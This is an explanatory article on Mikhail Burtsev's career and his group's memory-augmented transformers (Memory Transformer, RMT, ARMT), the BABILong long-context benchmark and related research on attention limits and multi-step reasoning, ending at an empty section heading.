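# Mikhail Burtsev on memory-augmented transformers and the road to AGI

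## Who Mikhail Burtsev is and why transformers need memory

Mikhail Burtsev is a Russian artificial intelligence researcher who works on neural networks with a trainable memory. He founded DeepPavlov, an open-source toolkit for building conversational programs, at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), and is now a fellow of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (LIMS). Most of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that read a text by comparing its pieces with one another, which takes much more computation as the text gets longer. Since 2020, Burtsev and younger colleagues have worked on a partial remedy, a small memory that the model fills as it reads. Their Recurrent Memory Transformer appeared in 2022.

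Burtsev has also spoken, in Russian and in English, about the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the general range of human intellectual abilities. Russian speakers usually call it "strong artificial intelligence". The question connecting the models to these opinions is how much of the progress needed for AGI would come from better memory. A model that has lost the opening of a long book by the time it reaches the end clearly lacks something, but it is much less clear that memory is the main thing it lacks.

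### From simulated evolution to chatbots

Burtsev studied microelectronics at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute and then earned a doctorate in computer science at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics, according to LIMS's *Mikhail Burtsev*. Math-Net.Ru's *Burtsev, Mikhail Sergeevich* lists his Keldysh preprints from 2000 to 2007. Several concern artificial life, which involves computer worlds where simple agents feed, breed and mutate. In *The Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (2002), for example, Burtsev gave every agent a modular neural network, encoded the network's settings in the agent's genome, and let the population evolve.

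In 2006, Burtsev and the complexity scientist Peter Turchin published *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles* in *Nature*. They wanted to know whether cooperation could arise among simulated agents that had been given no strategies. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, as The Panda's Thumb's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) explains, and at first could only move towards food, eat it and divide. Mutations then changed the connections between their senses and their actions. Agents that could not tell one another apart evolved the aggressive and evasive strategies that game theorists already knew. Cooperation also appeared when each agent carried a visible inherited marker that made relatives look alike, with some agents sharing a cell with their kin and driving off intruders together.

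Burtsev and Turchin had given their 2006 agents only senses, actions and a way of changing the links between them. The later memory models may reflect the same habit, since their designers add blank storage and let the model learn to use it during training. The 2006 agents' networks ran from senses to actions in a single layer, so apart from its own energy level an agent kept no trace of what it had met before. By 2013 Burtsev was writing with K. V. Lakhman about short-term memory in neural-network agents with goals.

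After Keldysh, he held senior research posts at the Anokhin Institute of Normal Physiology and later at the Kurchatov Institute, and visiting positions at Cambridge. He probably wrote his 2012 to 2015 papers on cultures of living neurons during this period.

Burtsev's turn to language began in 2015 on a "foresight fleet", a planning retreat that sailed down the Volga while its passengers discussed which technologies might open new markets for Russian companies. In a 2020 interview, *Where the world of neural networks is heading*, he recalled that the discussion settled on personal assistants, and the resulting plan grew into iPavlov, an MIPT project with the bank Sberbank as partner. ICT.Moscow's *iPavlov* dates the launch to 2017. The project produced the open library DeepPavlov, whose first public version came out at the beginning of 2018. An MIPT spin-off company, also called iPavlov,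 later continued the project. The laboratory entered Amazon's Alexa Prize, a university contest to build a chatbot that a person would want to talk to for 20 minutes. Its system held about 100,000 conversations with users in the United States, who rated it roughly 3.4 out of 5.

The text of a 20-minute conversation keeps growing, and a chatbot that loses the beginning will soon contradict itself or repeat a question. This problem may plausibly have led Burtsev from chatbots to memory, though he does not say so in the interview. The two lines of work also shared people. DeepPavlov's *Who We Are* lists Yuri Kuratov and Aydar Bulatov, later his co-authors on the memory models, in its fundamental research team, and gives Bulatov's subject as working memory in neural networks.

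Burtsev then helped to lead the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow. AIRI's 2022 annual report, *Годовой отчёт*, lists him as director of exploratory research and head of a group on new neural architectures; LIMS gives the first post as Scientific Director. At LIMS, where he is a Landau AI Fellow, he works on memory-augmented networks, continual learning and AI-assisted mathematics. He also continues to pursue his older interest at the London School of Economics, where he holds a visiting fellowship in psychological and behavioural science from December 2024 to November 2027. LSE's *Dr Mikhail Burtsev* says he studies "how cooperation drives the emergence of complex organisation".

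### What attention does, and what it costs

Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The same method works on any string of symbols. At AIRI, Burtsev's group and a bioinformatics group trained a transformer on the human genome, and their tokenizer cut about 4,000 letters of DNA into 512 tokens, or nearly eight letters to a token.

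At the start a token's vector carries no information about the company the token keeps. The word "it" has the same vector whatever it refers to. A transformer fixes this with attention, the operation that compares tokens and mixes their information. From each token's vector the network computes three new ones: a query (roughly, what this token is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it will hand over). To update token *i*, the network multiplies its query with the key of every token *j*, which yields one score per pair, and then turns the scores into weights:

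weight of *j* for *i* = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. The sum at the bottom runs over all the tokens, so the weights for token *i* add up to one. Suppose "it" scores 2 against "cup", 1 against "shelf" and 0 against "fell", and ignore the rest of the sentence. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector for "it" is the sum of the three values multiplied by these weights, so "cup" contributes the most. A transformer does this in several parallel "heads" in each layer.

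Full attention scores each token against every token in the text, including itself, so a text of n tokens takes n² comparisons. A text of 1,000 tokens takes a million comparisons, and a text ten times as long takes a hundred million, or a hundred times as many. Models that generate text compare each token only with itself and the tokens before it, which cuts the count to n(n + 1)/2. For the 1,000-token text, that is 500,500 comparisons, about half as many, but the growth is still quadratic.

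Attention's quadratic growth matters little for short texts, because most of a transformer's computation there is other work that grows only in proportion to n. In a standard layer with vectors of width w, this other work takes about 12nw² multiplications, while the full comparing and mixing in attention takes about 2n²w. The two are equal when n is six times w, or about 4,600 tokens for a width of 768, which is common in small models. At 100,000 tokens, attention takes over twenty times as many multiplications as the rest of the layer. Software can save a lot of computer memory by not storing the whole table of attention scores at once, but it still has to compute them.

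The number of tokens that a model can attend to at once is its context window. Text outside the window has no effect on the output. The AIRI genome model, for example, had a window of about 4,000 letters. The human genome has more than three billion, so it fills some 750,000 windows, and the model can't relate any of them to another. Windows have since grown much larger, and in 2024 Google offered one of a million tokens with its Gemini 1.5 Pro. Quadratic growth in computation therefore doesn't rule out long windows, but it does make them demanding. At a million tokens, full attention requires a trillion comparisons for each head in each layer.

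### Where a model can keep information

Besides using its context window, a language model stores information in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, which hold most of what it has learned. (These are distinct from the attention weights above, which the model computes afresh for every text.) Training adjusts the connection weights, millions at a time, until the network associates words as its training texts do, as LIMS's *Probing AI's limits* describes. Weights can hold an immense amount of information, but in a blended form, and they normally stay fixed after training, so reading a contract doesn't change them. Developers can train the model further on the contract, but this costs money and may damage what it learned earlier. Continual learning, the other memory-related subject on Burtsev's LIMS page, is the attempt to keep training a network on new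 material without that damage.

By contrast, a transformer can use information in its context immediately and word for word. Attending to that information takes compute, and the information is lost when the session ends unless another program saves it.

An outside database can be far larger than any context window. In the usual method, called retrieval, a program splits a collection of documents into passages and computes a vector for each. When a question arrives, the program computes its vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and pastes them into the context before the question. The model then attends to a few thousand tokens instead of the whole collection. This works well when some passage resembles the question, but badly when the answer is spread across many passages. For example, there may be no single passage that shows which character in a novel changes her mind most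 often, so answering requires reading the book and keeping count. The retrieved passages must also fit in the window.

In the 2020 interview, Burtsev proposed connecting GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, to Wikidata, a graph of facts about the world. He said that a model able to use such a knowledge base would be a leap forward. He complained that GPT generated text without any purpose and without tying it to the situation at hand. His memory models, the first of which dates from the same year, address a different problem, the length of the text.

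Recurrence is another way to retain information from earlier text. A recurrent network reads its input in order and keeps a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at each step. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the network permanently loses anything it doesn't store in the state.

A transformer can use the same idea by reading a long text in segments of equal length. Ten segments of 1,000 tokens need ten million comparisons, while the undivided text of 10,000 tokens needs a hundred million. But the segments are as cut off from one another as the 750,000 windows of the genome unless information passes between them.

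In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev and colleagues (2020) placed a few extra trainable vectors, called memory tokens, in front of the ordinary tokens of a text. Memory tokens don't represent words, but they take part in attention like any other token, so the network can use them as a scratchpad for information about the whole text. In machine translation, a six-layer model with 10 memory tokens did better than the same transformer without them, and using 20 improved it further. A stricter variant, in which information about the whole text had to pass through the memory, also worked but translated worse. In these experiments, memory was more useful as an addition to direct comparison between tokens than as a replacement for it.

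Computer vision researchers later added similar spare tokens, which they called registers, to image transformers and used them to clean up stray distortions in the attention patterns. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) traces both lines of work and treats registers and memory tokens as one mechanism.

Memory tokens alone do not increase the length of text a model can handle. Adding 20 of them to a text of 1,000 tokens raises the number of comparisons from 1,000,000 to 1,040,400. They save work only when the model reads the text in segments and passes the memory from each segment to the next. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev took this step in 2022.

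## How the Recurrent Memory Transformer works

The memory tokens of 2020 improved translation, but the better scores alone do not show that the model stored anything in them, since extra tokens might only have made training easier. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev and his co-authors therefore removed the memory tokens from trained models before translating. With its 20 memory tokens, the larger model had scored 25.58 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The same transformer without memory scored 24.65. When the researchers removed the 20 tokens, the score fell to 3.87. A model trained with 10 tokens also dropped from 25.07 to 7.87 when it received 30. These drops show that the models had come to depend on their memory.

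Maps of the attention weights suggest how the models used the memory. In the early layers, memory tokens attended to particular words of a German sentence, such as "Technik" and "Intelligenz". In the middle layers they attended mostly to one another, and the part of the network that produces the translation then attended to them. Burtsev and colleagues interpreted these patterns as writing to memory, processing its contents and reading from it. They had not programmed any of these operations. Adding memory to an already trained model helped less reliably. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, improved on only six of nine language-understanding tasks.

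### From one segment to the next

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, used the same kind of token to connect one segment with the next. Their program cuts a text into segments of equal length. It puts a small number of memory vectors in front of the first segment and a copy of the same vectors behind it, and an ordinary transformer processes the whole row. By the top layer, the vectors at the back have mixed in information from the segment. The program keeps these and puts them at both ends of the second segment, and so on to the end of the text. In symbols:

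[–, Yₜ, Mₜ₊₁] = Transformer([Mₜ, Xₜ, Mₜ])

Xₜ stands for the tokens of segment t, and Mₜ for the memory the model receives with them. Yₜ is the output for the segment, which the model uses to predict words, and Mₜ₊₁ is the memory for the next segment. The dash marks the output of the front memory tokens, which the program discards.

Suppose a contract names the tenant in its first segment, and a question about the tenant comes at the end of the third. While the model processes the first segment, the memory tokens at the back attend to the name and store it. The second segment contains nothing relevant, so the back tokens have to copy the name from the front tokens. In the third segment, the question's tokens attend to the front memory and retrieve the name. Bulatov and colleagues saw all three patterns in the attention maps of models they had trained to copy strings of symbols.

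Memory tokens must be at both ends of the segment because in decoders, the models that generate text, a token can't attend to anything after it. Memory tokens only at the front could not collect information from the segment, which comes after them. If they were only at the back, they could collect information, but the segment's own tokens could not attend to them. The model therefore reads from the front group and writes to the back group. In an encoder such as BERT, which analyses a finished text, every token can attend to every other, so a single group at the front can do both jobs and the formula shortens to [Mₜ₊₁, Yₜ] = Transformer([Mₜ, Xₜ]).

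Neither version changes the transformer itself, so researchers can add the memory to a pretrained model. Many earlier recurrent designs needed new layers or special rules for updating their memory.

In May 2023 Burtsev compared the method with reading a book. "When you open your book, you can see only two pages," he told the news site Sifted, and earlier transformers could work only with those pages. Recurrent memory lets a model "accumulate what was important on the previous pages" and combine it with the present ones, as Smith (2023) reported in *From 50 pages to all of Harry Potter*. The comparison is good, except that an RMT model, unlike a human reader, cannot turn back to an earlier segment, so it must select what to store before it receives the question.

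### Learning what to write

The model learns what to put in its memory only from its mistakes in later segments, which training has to trace back to what the model wrote earlier. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each connection weight would change the error. RMT uses backpropagation through time, which continues this calculation through the memory vectors into the previous segment and adjusts the weights that produced them.

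Bulatov and colleagues varied how many earlier segments the error calculation went back through, from zero to four, and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 10 memory tokens and segments of 50 tokens, perplexity was 30.69 when errors stopped at the segment boundary and 26.25 when they went back through four segments. In the first case the model still received a memory, but training had not rewarded it for writing anything useful there.

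Sending the error signal further back takes a lot of computer memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every segment involved. Bulatov and colleagues ran out of graphics-card memory when they used larger memories and longer chains of segments, and training became unstable. All recurrent networks have this difficulty. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) explains that the error signal may vanish or explode as it travels back, which makes links over long distances hard to learn. If each step multiplied the signal by 0.9, only about half a percent would remain after 50 steps, while a factor of 1.1 would make it grow 117-fold.

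### The cost of a million tokens

If RMT splits a text of a million tokens into segments of 500 and adds 10 memory tokens at each end of every segment, the transformer processes 2,000 sequences of 520 vectors each. This takes 520², or 270,400, comparisons per segment and about 541 million in total. Full attention over the undivided text takes a trillion, about 1,850 times as many. Doubling the length of the text only doubles the number of comparisons for RMT.

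The saving in total computation is smaller, since the rest of each layer processes every token either way. For a model of width 768, the formulas in the previous section show total computation falling about 190-fold. Larger models save less because more of their computation is outside attention. In *Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT*, Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues (2023) estimated the savings for Meta's OPT family of language models on a text of 2,048,000 tokens. They found that segments with recurrent memory would cut computation 295-fold for the smallest model and 29-fold for the largest, which has 175 billion connection weights.

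RMT also saves computer memory. Only one segment has to be on the graphics card at a time, so a longer text needs no more memory than a shorter one. In his summary of *Transformers with memory*, a 2025 talk, Burtsev described RMT's contribution as making computation grow in proportion to length while memory use stays constant.

In exchange, the model has to read the segments in order. The first layer can't begin segment 2 until the last layer has finished segment 1, because the last layer's output supplies the memory. For a model with 12 layers, 2,000 segments make a chain of 24,000 steps. An ordinary transformer reading a finished text can process all the positions in a layer at once, so its chain has only 12 steps, though each is much larger. Graphics cards are fast because they do many calculations at once, and a long chain of small steps leaves much of the hardware idle. Sivtsov, Rodkin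 and colleagues later found a schedule that overlaps the work on different segments (*Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts*, 2025). It requires each layer to have its own memory, as in the 2024 successor ARMT, so it doesn't work for the original RMT.

### The comparison with Transformer-XL

In 2022 the obvious model to compare with RMT was Transformer-XL, a 2019 design that also reads a text in segments. It saves the vectors that every layer computed for the most recent tokens, and the next segment attends to this cache as extra context. Training doesn't pass errors back into the cache, so Transformer-XL doesn't learn to store information for later use, as RMT can.

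Bulatov and colleagues first compared RMT with Transformer-XL on artificial tasks, including writing out a string of symbols twice and writing it backwards. Both models were perfect when everything fitted in one segment. With six segments, Transformer-XL's average accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points, and with nine it was close to that of a model with no memory. RMT still copied perfectly in a run that divided 360 tokens into nine segments. When they fixed the memory at 60 tokens and kept lengthening the string, Transformer-XL soon failed, while RMT began to decline only beyond 720 tokens.

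A third task was to solve quadratic equations. The equation, working and answer took up 180 characters, split into six segments. RMT got 99% of the answers right and Transformer-XL got 93%. An ordinary transformer that saw all 180 characters at once also reached 99%, so splitting the text did not reduce RMT's accuracy. In a task that involved looking up the value for a given key, RMT was slightly ahead of Transformer-XL with up to four segments but behind it with five.

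On Wikipedia text, the Recurrent Memory Transformer's main advantage over Transformer-XL was its smaller memory. The table gives results for 16-layer models reading segments of 50 tokens. Transformer-XL stores a vector for each cached position in every layer, so a cache of 10 positions holds 160 vectors.

| Model | Vectors passed to the next segment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without memory | 0 | 39.05 |
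| Transformer-XL, cache of 10 | 160 | 28.98 |
| RMT, 1 memory token | 1 | 28.40 |
| Transformer-XL, cache of 50 | 800 | 26.54 |
| RMT, 10 memory tokens | 10 | 26.25 |
| Transformer-XL, cache of 200 | 3,200 | 25.14 |

A single RMT vector helped slightly more than 160 cached ones, which is good evidence that the model learned to compress. But Transformer-XL predicted the text best once its cache was large enough, and RMT could not catch up by adding tokens because the benefit faded between 5 and 50. Bulatov and colleagues also combined the two, using the cache as short-term memory and the RMT tokens as long-term memory. With longer segments of 150 tokens, the combined model reached a perplexity of 23.99, against 24.12 for their Transformer-XL. However, that combined model had trained for twice as long, and those trained for the usual time did no better than Transformer-XL alone.

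The most practical result came from adding 10 memory tokens to existing models and training the models to recognise extremely partisan news articles. With RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the score rose from 94.87 to 98.11 out of 100 when the model could read four segments instead of one. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 96.60.

### Two million tokens

The 2023 study made RMT widely known. In it, Bulatov, Kuratov, Yermek Kapushev and Burtsev added 10 memory tokens to BERT, which can process 512 tokens at a time. Another three tokens were special markers, which left 499 for text in each segment. The researchers then hid simple facts in long stretches of unrelated prose and put a question at the end.

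In the memorisation task, the fact always came first. The text might begin by stating that Daniel went back to the hallway, continue with irrelevant sentences, and end by asking where Daniel is. BERT chose the answer from six places, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. In the detection task, the fact could be anywhere in the text, so the model also had to notice it.

The reasoning task hid two facts, for example that the hallway is east of the bathroom and that the bedroom is west of the bathroom. The question was what the bathroom is east of, and the answer is the bedroom. This takes little reasoning, because the second fact is enough to answer the question once the model has reversed the relation. The model must keep both facts because the question could concern either one, and this makes the task harder.

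Training followed a curriculum of growing length. The model first learned a task in one segment. When it had mastered that, the researchers added a second segment, then a third, up to seven. This turned out to be essential: a model that started directly with four segments never learned the memorisation task at all. The likely reason is that in a short text the error signal has only a little way to travel, so the model can learn to store a fact before it has to preserve one. (Smith's article describes curriculum learning as feeding in a text segment by segment. That is the recurrence; the curriculum is the order of the training, from short texts to long ones.)

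Models trained on five or more segments were nearly perfect on texts twice as long as any they had trained on. Bulatov and colleagues then tested texts of up to 4,096 segments, or 2,043,904 tokens, 585 times the longest training text. They show the accuracy at that length only in a chart, but they describe it as high and write that the model performed "surprisingly well". Detection was the easiest task at these lengths and reasoning the hardest. The model used 3.6 gigabytes of graphics-card memory throughout.

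A model trained on seven segments could handle 4,096 because nearly all of them contain nothing to store, so the model only has to copy its memory forward unchanged. The attention maps show it doing so. Once it can copy without error, the number of repetitions hardly matters. This was still an achievement, since small errors could easily have built up over thousands of steps. But the result shows how long the memory lasts more than how much it holds, because the model had only one or two short sentences to remember, whether the text was a thousand tokens long or two million.

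The prose around the facts also came from a different source, a collection of long texts for reading-comprehension tests. Its style differs so much from that of the facts and questions that picking out the questions was trivial, as the researchers acknowledge. Sifted's headline comparison with the *Harry Potter* series, which is about 1.5 million tokens long, is therefore fair only in terms of length. Following seven novels requires keeping track of hundreds of people and events, and nothing marks the important ones in advance.

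The result was a striking record for length at the time. The researchers listed the context window of GPT-4 at 32,000 tokens and that of Anthropic's Claude at 100,000. Google's million-token window followed within a year.

### Ordinary text and the size of the memory

Burtsev told Sifted that recurrent memory would lead to "better quality of reasoning and of remembering". He contrasted it with the outside databases that personal assistants relied on, and expected models to better understand DNA sequences and financial data over time. Two tests on more natural material in the same 2023 study had more modest results.

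In the first, the researchers gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, two memory tokens and trained it on scientific papers. It predicted the text better than GPT-2 without memory, especially at the start of a segment, where the ordinary model has no context. Showing GPT-2 the actual preceding text helped more but took more computation. In *Beyond Attention*, a draft of the study submitted to a conference in 2023, the team extended the history to over a million tokens. Beyond a certain length, perplexity stopped changing, so the additional text neither improved nor worsened the model's predictions.

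The second test used mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The model read a theorem, then a shuffled list of useful and useless lemmas (results already proved), and finally the proof. Memory again improved prediction, but training on four or more segments did not improve it further on long sequences. The researchers suspected that the model was mainly remembering the first half of the lemma split by a segment boundary. This is the easiest way to reduce the error, but it has little to do with finding the right lemma for a proof.

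Later work by Burtsev's group makes it less likely that these results occur because a few vectors can't hold enough information. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of trained language models and adjusted only one vector in front of the text until the model could reproduce a chosen passage from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tried, a single vector could hold 1,568 tokens at an accuracy of at least 99%. Part of this capacity came from the model's ability to predict English, but a vector could still hold 792 tokens of random words. A smaller Llama model recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. Pythia-160M, one of the smaller models in the study, recovered only 80 tokens from one vector.

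Networks that compress a text by reading it usually achieve no more than a tenfold reduction without loss. So the vectors have plenty of room, and the hard part is learning to fill them well. Kuratov and colleagues had an easier task than RMT, because they fitted each vector to one passage and knew exactly what it had to preserve. RMT writes in a single pass and reuses the same few vectors for every segment. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, that details lost in such an update are generally unrecoverable. According to the 2023 paper, full attention might still be better at remembering general information if resources were unlimited, because it can consult the past exactly and RMT has only a compressed version.

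## Associative memory, long-text tests and the depth of reasoning

In the two-million-token test of 2023, the hidden facts were easy to spot because they were so different from the text around them. Burtsev's group then built a harder test, BABILong, which other laboratories now use. The group also built a successor to RMT that did better than RMT on BABILong.

### Facts hidden in old books

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) takes 20 kinds of question from bAbI, a 2016 set of simple reasoning tasks, and hides the facts needed to answer them in the text of books. The facts come from a simulation in which characters walk between rooms and carry objects. A program writes each event as a short sentence and scatters the sentences, in their original order, through as much of a book as the tester wants.

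For example, "Mary got the milk there" might appear in one chapter and "Mary travelled to the hallway" in a much later one. The question at the end is "Where is the milk?" The answer is the hallway, since Mary was carrying the milk, and finding it takes both sentences. A question like this can come with 68 event sentences, of which only two matter and most of the others are distractors. If the answer depends on three facts, there can be 320 event sentences.

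Kuratov and colleagues tested 34 language models and counted 85% accuracy as satisfactory. On questions that required one fact, most models stayed above that mark only up to about 4,000 tokens, while GPT-4 did so up to 16,000 and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000. On questions that required two facts, no model reached 85% when the input included any book text. The researchers concluded that popular models made effective use of only 10 to 20% of their context windows.

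Retrieval answered about 60% of one-fact questions correctly regardless of the text's length, but it did worse than guessing when a question needed two or three facts. In the milk example, the sentence about the hallway doesn't mention milk, so a search for passages resembling the question tends to miss it. An ordinary search also ignores the order of events, so it can't identify where Mary went last. The researchers did not try to optimise the retrieval, so a better system might have scored higher.

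RMT did much better. The group added 16 memory tokens to GPT-2, which has 137 million weights, and trained it on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy fell only slightly on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and the model could still answer questions at 11.1 million tokens. Mamba, a recurrent network of similar size, was better at three-fact questions, but its software was too slow for texts beyond 128,000 tokens.

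The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because each RMT model had trained on 10,000 examples of the one kind of question it then answered, while GPT-4 had no such training. When Kuratov and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B on 1,000 one-fact examples, both models' scores rose sharply and no longer fell with length, though the recurrent models stayed ahead. A trained model can also learn to recognize the small vocabulary of names and objects used in the facts. A later paper from the group, *Mastering long context multi task reasoning with transformers and recurrent memory*, removes part of the objection. It reports that a single RMT, told which kind of question to expect, learned five kinds at once and achieved the best results for texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

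### How ARMT stores and corrects an entry

RMT passes all its information between segments in a few vectors, which it rewrites each time. *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues, 2024) gives each layer a larger store, a matrix that links keys to values. At the end of a segment, the layer computes a key and a value from each of its memory tokens and writes the pair into the matrix. In the next segment, the layer computes a query from every token and uses it to look up a value. The matrix never grows, so a lookup takes the same amount of computation however many segments came before.

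For a single memory token, the paper's formulas are:

- Look up the old value: v̄ = Aφ(k) / zᵀφ(k)
- Correct the matrix: A ← A + β(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)
- Update the normaliser: z ← z + γφ(k), with γ = 1 − zᵀφ(k) / ‖φ(k)‖²
- Read with a query: y = Aφ(q) / zᵀφ(q)

A is the matrix, k the key, v the new value and q the query. The fixed function φ helps keep different keys distinct. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a matrix. The vector z records which keys are already in use, so that retrieved values have the right size. The model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the memory token to set how strongly it writes to the matrix.

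Suppose φ turns two keys into the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their values are 3 and 5, and β is 1. Then A is (3, 5) and z is (1, 1). To replace the 3 with a 7, the layer looks up the old value, 3, and adds the difference, 4, in the direction of the first key, so A becomes (7, 5). The key was already in use, so γ is 0 and z doesn't change. Queries that match the two keys now return 7 and 5. If the layer had added 7 without subtracting the old value, A would be (10, 5), and with the same z the queries would return 10 and 5.

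The correction to z matters as much as the correction to A. With γ fixed at 1, z would become (2, 1), and the first query would return 7/2, or 3.5. The error would grow with further rewriting, and the hundredth value written under a key would contribute only a hundredth of itself to the answer. When Rodkin and colleagues left the correction out, they saw serious forgetting of this kind after hundreds of rewrites. Real keys are also rarely perpendicular, so changing one entry slightly disturbs others, which limits how much the matrix can hold.

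In a test where new values replaced old ones, ARMT was trained on 50 key-value pairs and still returned the latest value after 500. It also remembered more pairs than Mamba with a memory of the same size. Giving RMT a separate memory in each layer without the matrix did not help, so ARMT's improvement probably came from the matrix.

### Fifty million tokens, and larger models

Rodkin and colleagues trained GPT-2 with ARMT on BABILong texts of 16,000 tokens and tested it on texts of up to 50 million tokens, about 3,000 times as long. At 50 million tokens, it answered 79.9% of one-fact questions correctly. On harder questions, the researchers report strong results up to 10 million tokens. Burtsev's abstract for his 2025 talk *Transformers with memory* describes the record as "reasonable question answering performance", which is fair because the model was trained for the test and still got about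 a fifth of the simplest questions wrong.

In *Extending LLM Context via Associative Recurrent Memory*, Kuzmin, Rodkin and colleagues, including Burtsev (2026), tested whether the method would work on larger models and more natural tasks. They added ARMT to Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with a billion weights and a window of 32,000 tokens. They limited its attention to segments of 1,024 tokens, so information from earlier segments had to pass through the memory. One task was to predict the types of variables in computer code. On inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, the ordinary model was right 79.7% of the time and ARMT 74.9%. Between 32,000 and 65,000 tokens, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 46.3%, while ARMT's was 74.1%.

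Much of that gap arises because the ordinary model can't process text beyond its window. Within the window, recurrent memory was somewhat worse than full attention, and the difference was larger on questions about government reports. On short inputs in that task, ARMT scored 0.299 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.351 for the ordinary model. But ARMT needed only about 12 gigabytes of graphics-card memory, instead of 40, for a batch of eight texts of 32,000 tokens. It was slower than the ordinary model on such small batches and faster on larger ones.

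Kuzmin and colleagues also found that most layers did not need the matrix. With ARMT in only five of Gemma's 26 layers, accuracy on the longest code inputs rose to 80.1%.

### What attention loses in a long text

RMT and ARMT both confine attention to short segments, mainly to save computation. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), which Burtsev co-wrote, suggests that this may have another benefit. The paper examines how well attention can single out the tokens that matter. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences lists it as "Limits of attention".

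Attention weights add up to one, so each token gets less weight on average as the number of tokens grows. If the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight lies between C₁/L and C₂/L, where L is the number of tokens and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For example, if all scores lie between −2 and 2, one token can get at most about 5% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 0.05% in a text of 100,000.

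The researchers then gave GPT-2 chapters of *War and Peace*, up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and examined all 144 of its attention heads. They combined the tokens with the highest weights and measured how far the result lay from the remaining tokens. When they selected more than about 6% of the text, or 60 tokens out of 1,024, the distances were statistically indistinguishable from those for a random selection. In another test, when they selected more than about 16 tokens, only 70 to 85% of them stood out clearly from the rest.

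A model can loosen this limit by learning larger scores. To keep half the total weight, a token's score must exceed all the others by roughly the natural logarithm of L. That lead is about 7 for a thousand tokens and only doubles, to about 14, for a million. Mudarisov and colleagues point out that sharper attention is harder to train, since tiny changes in the scores cause large changes in the weights. They mention methods that reduce the problem, such as scaling the scores with the logarithm of the length.

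The paper also does not argue directly for recurrent memory. Short segments keep L small, but the paper warns that compressed memories reduce computation without fixing the weakness and may make it worse. Its experiments used an old, small model and short texts, so the claim about very long inputs relies on the mathematics.

### How many steps ahead a model can reason

BABILong mostly tests whether a model can find and retain facts. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), also co-authored by Burtsev, examines how many steps of reasoning a model can carry out once it has the facts. The test uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours.

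Suppose a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Then 0001000 becomes 0010100, which becomes 0100010. Once you know the rule, the second row is easy to predict, but predicting the third without writing down the second requires doing two steps in your head.

In the experiments, each row had 20 cells, and each cell's new state depended on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. A model was given ten successive rows and had to infer the rule and predict a row one to four steps ahead. The researchers trained on 950,000 examples and tested on 100,000 whose rules were absent from the training data, so memorising rules could not help.

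A four-layer transformer predicted the next row with 95% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 40% for two steps ahead and below 25% for three or four. Making the layers wider hardly helped. Adding layers improved three-step prediction up to about 12 layers, but four-step prediction stayed poor even with 16. The researchers then kept four layers and tried other ways to give the model more computation.

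| Four-layer model | Steps ahead it could predict |
|---|---|
| Transformer, Mamba or LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 1 |
| Transformer that can repeat layers when needed | 2 |
| ARMT | 2 |
| Transformer trained by reinforcement learning to write out "thinking" tokens | 3 |
| Transformer or ARMT trained to write out every intermediate row | 4 |

ARMT read two rows per segment, and the researchers suggest that this made it represent the rule separately from the current row. Its memory therefore added about one step of reasoning. Writing out the intermediate rows added three, with accuracy above 90% throughout, and the plain transformer did slightly better than ARMT with this method. Training a model to write out these rows requires examples that show them, and such examples are often unavailable for real problems. Reinforcement learning needed only a reward for the final answer.

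These models were tiny and the task was artificial. The researchers also gave commercial and open models a version of the task described in words, in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 70% of the time, whether it had to look one round ahead or four. With 20 friends and a more complex rule, no model reached 10%. The models tested were from 2025, so the scores do not show what the best models can do now.

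A model can also combine recurrent memory with repeated computation. The model in *Universal Transformers Need Memory* runs the same layers several times on a problem and keeps its memory tokens from one pass to the next, as a kind of working memory.

### The rivals in 2026

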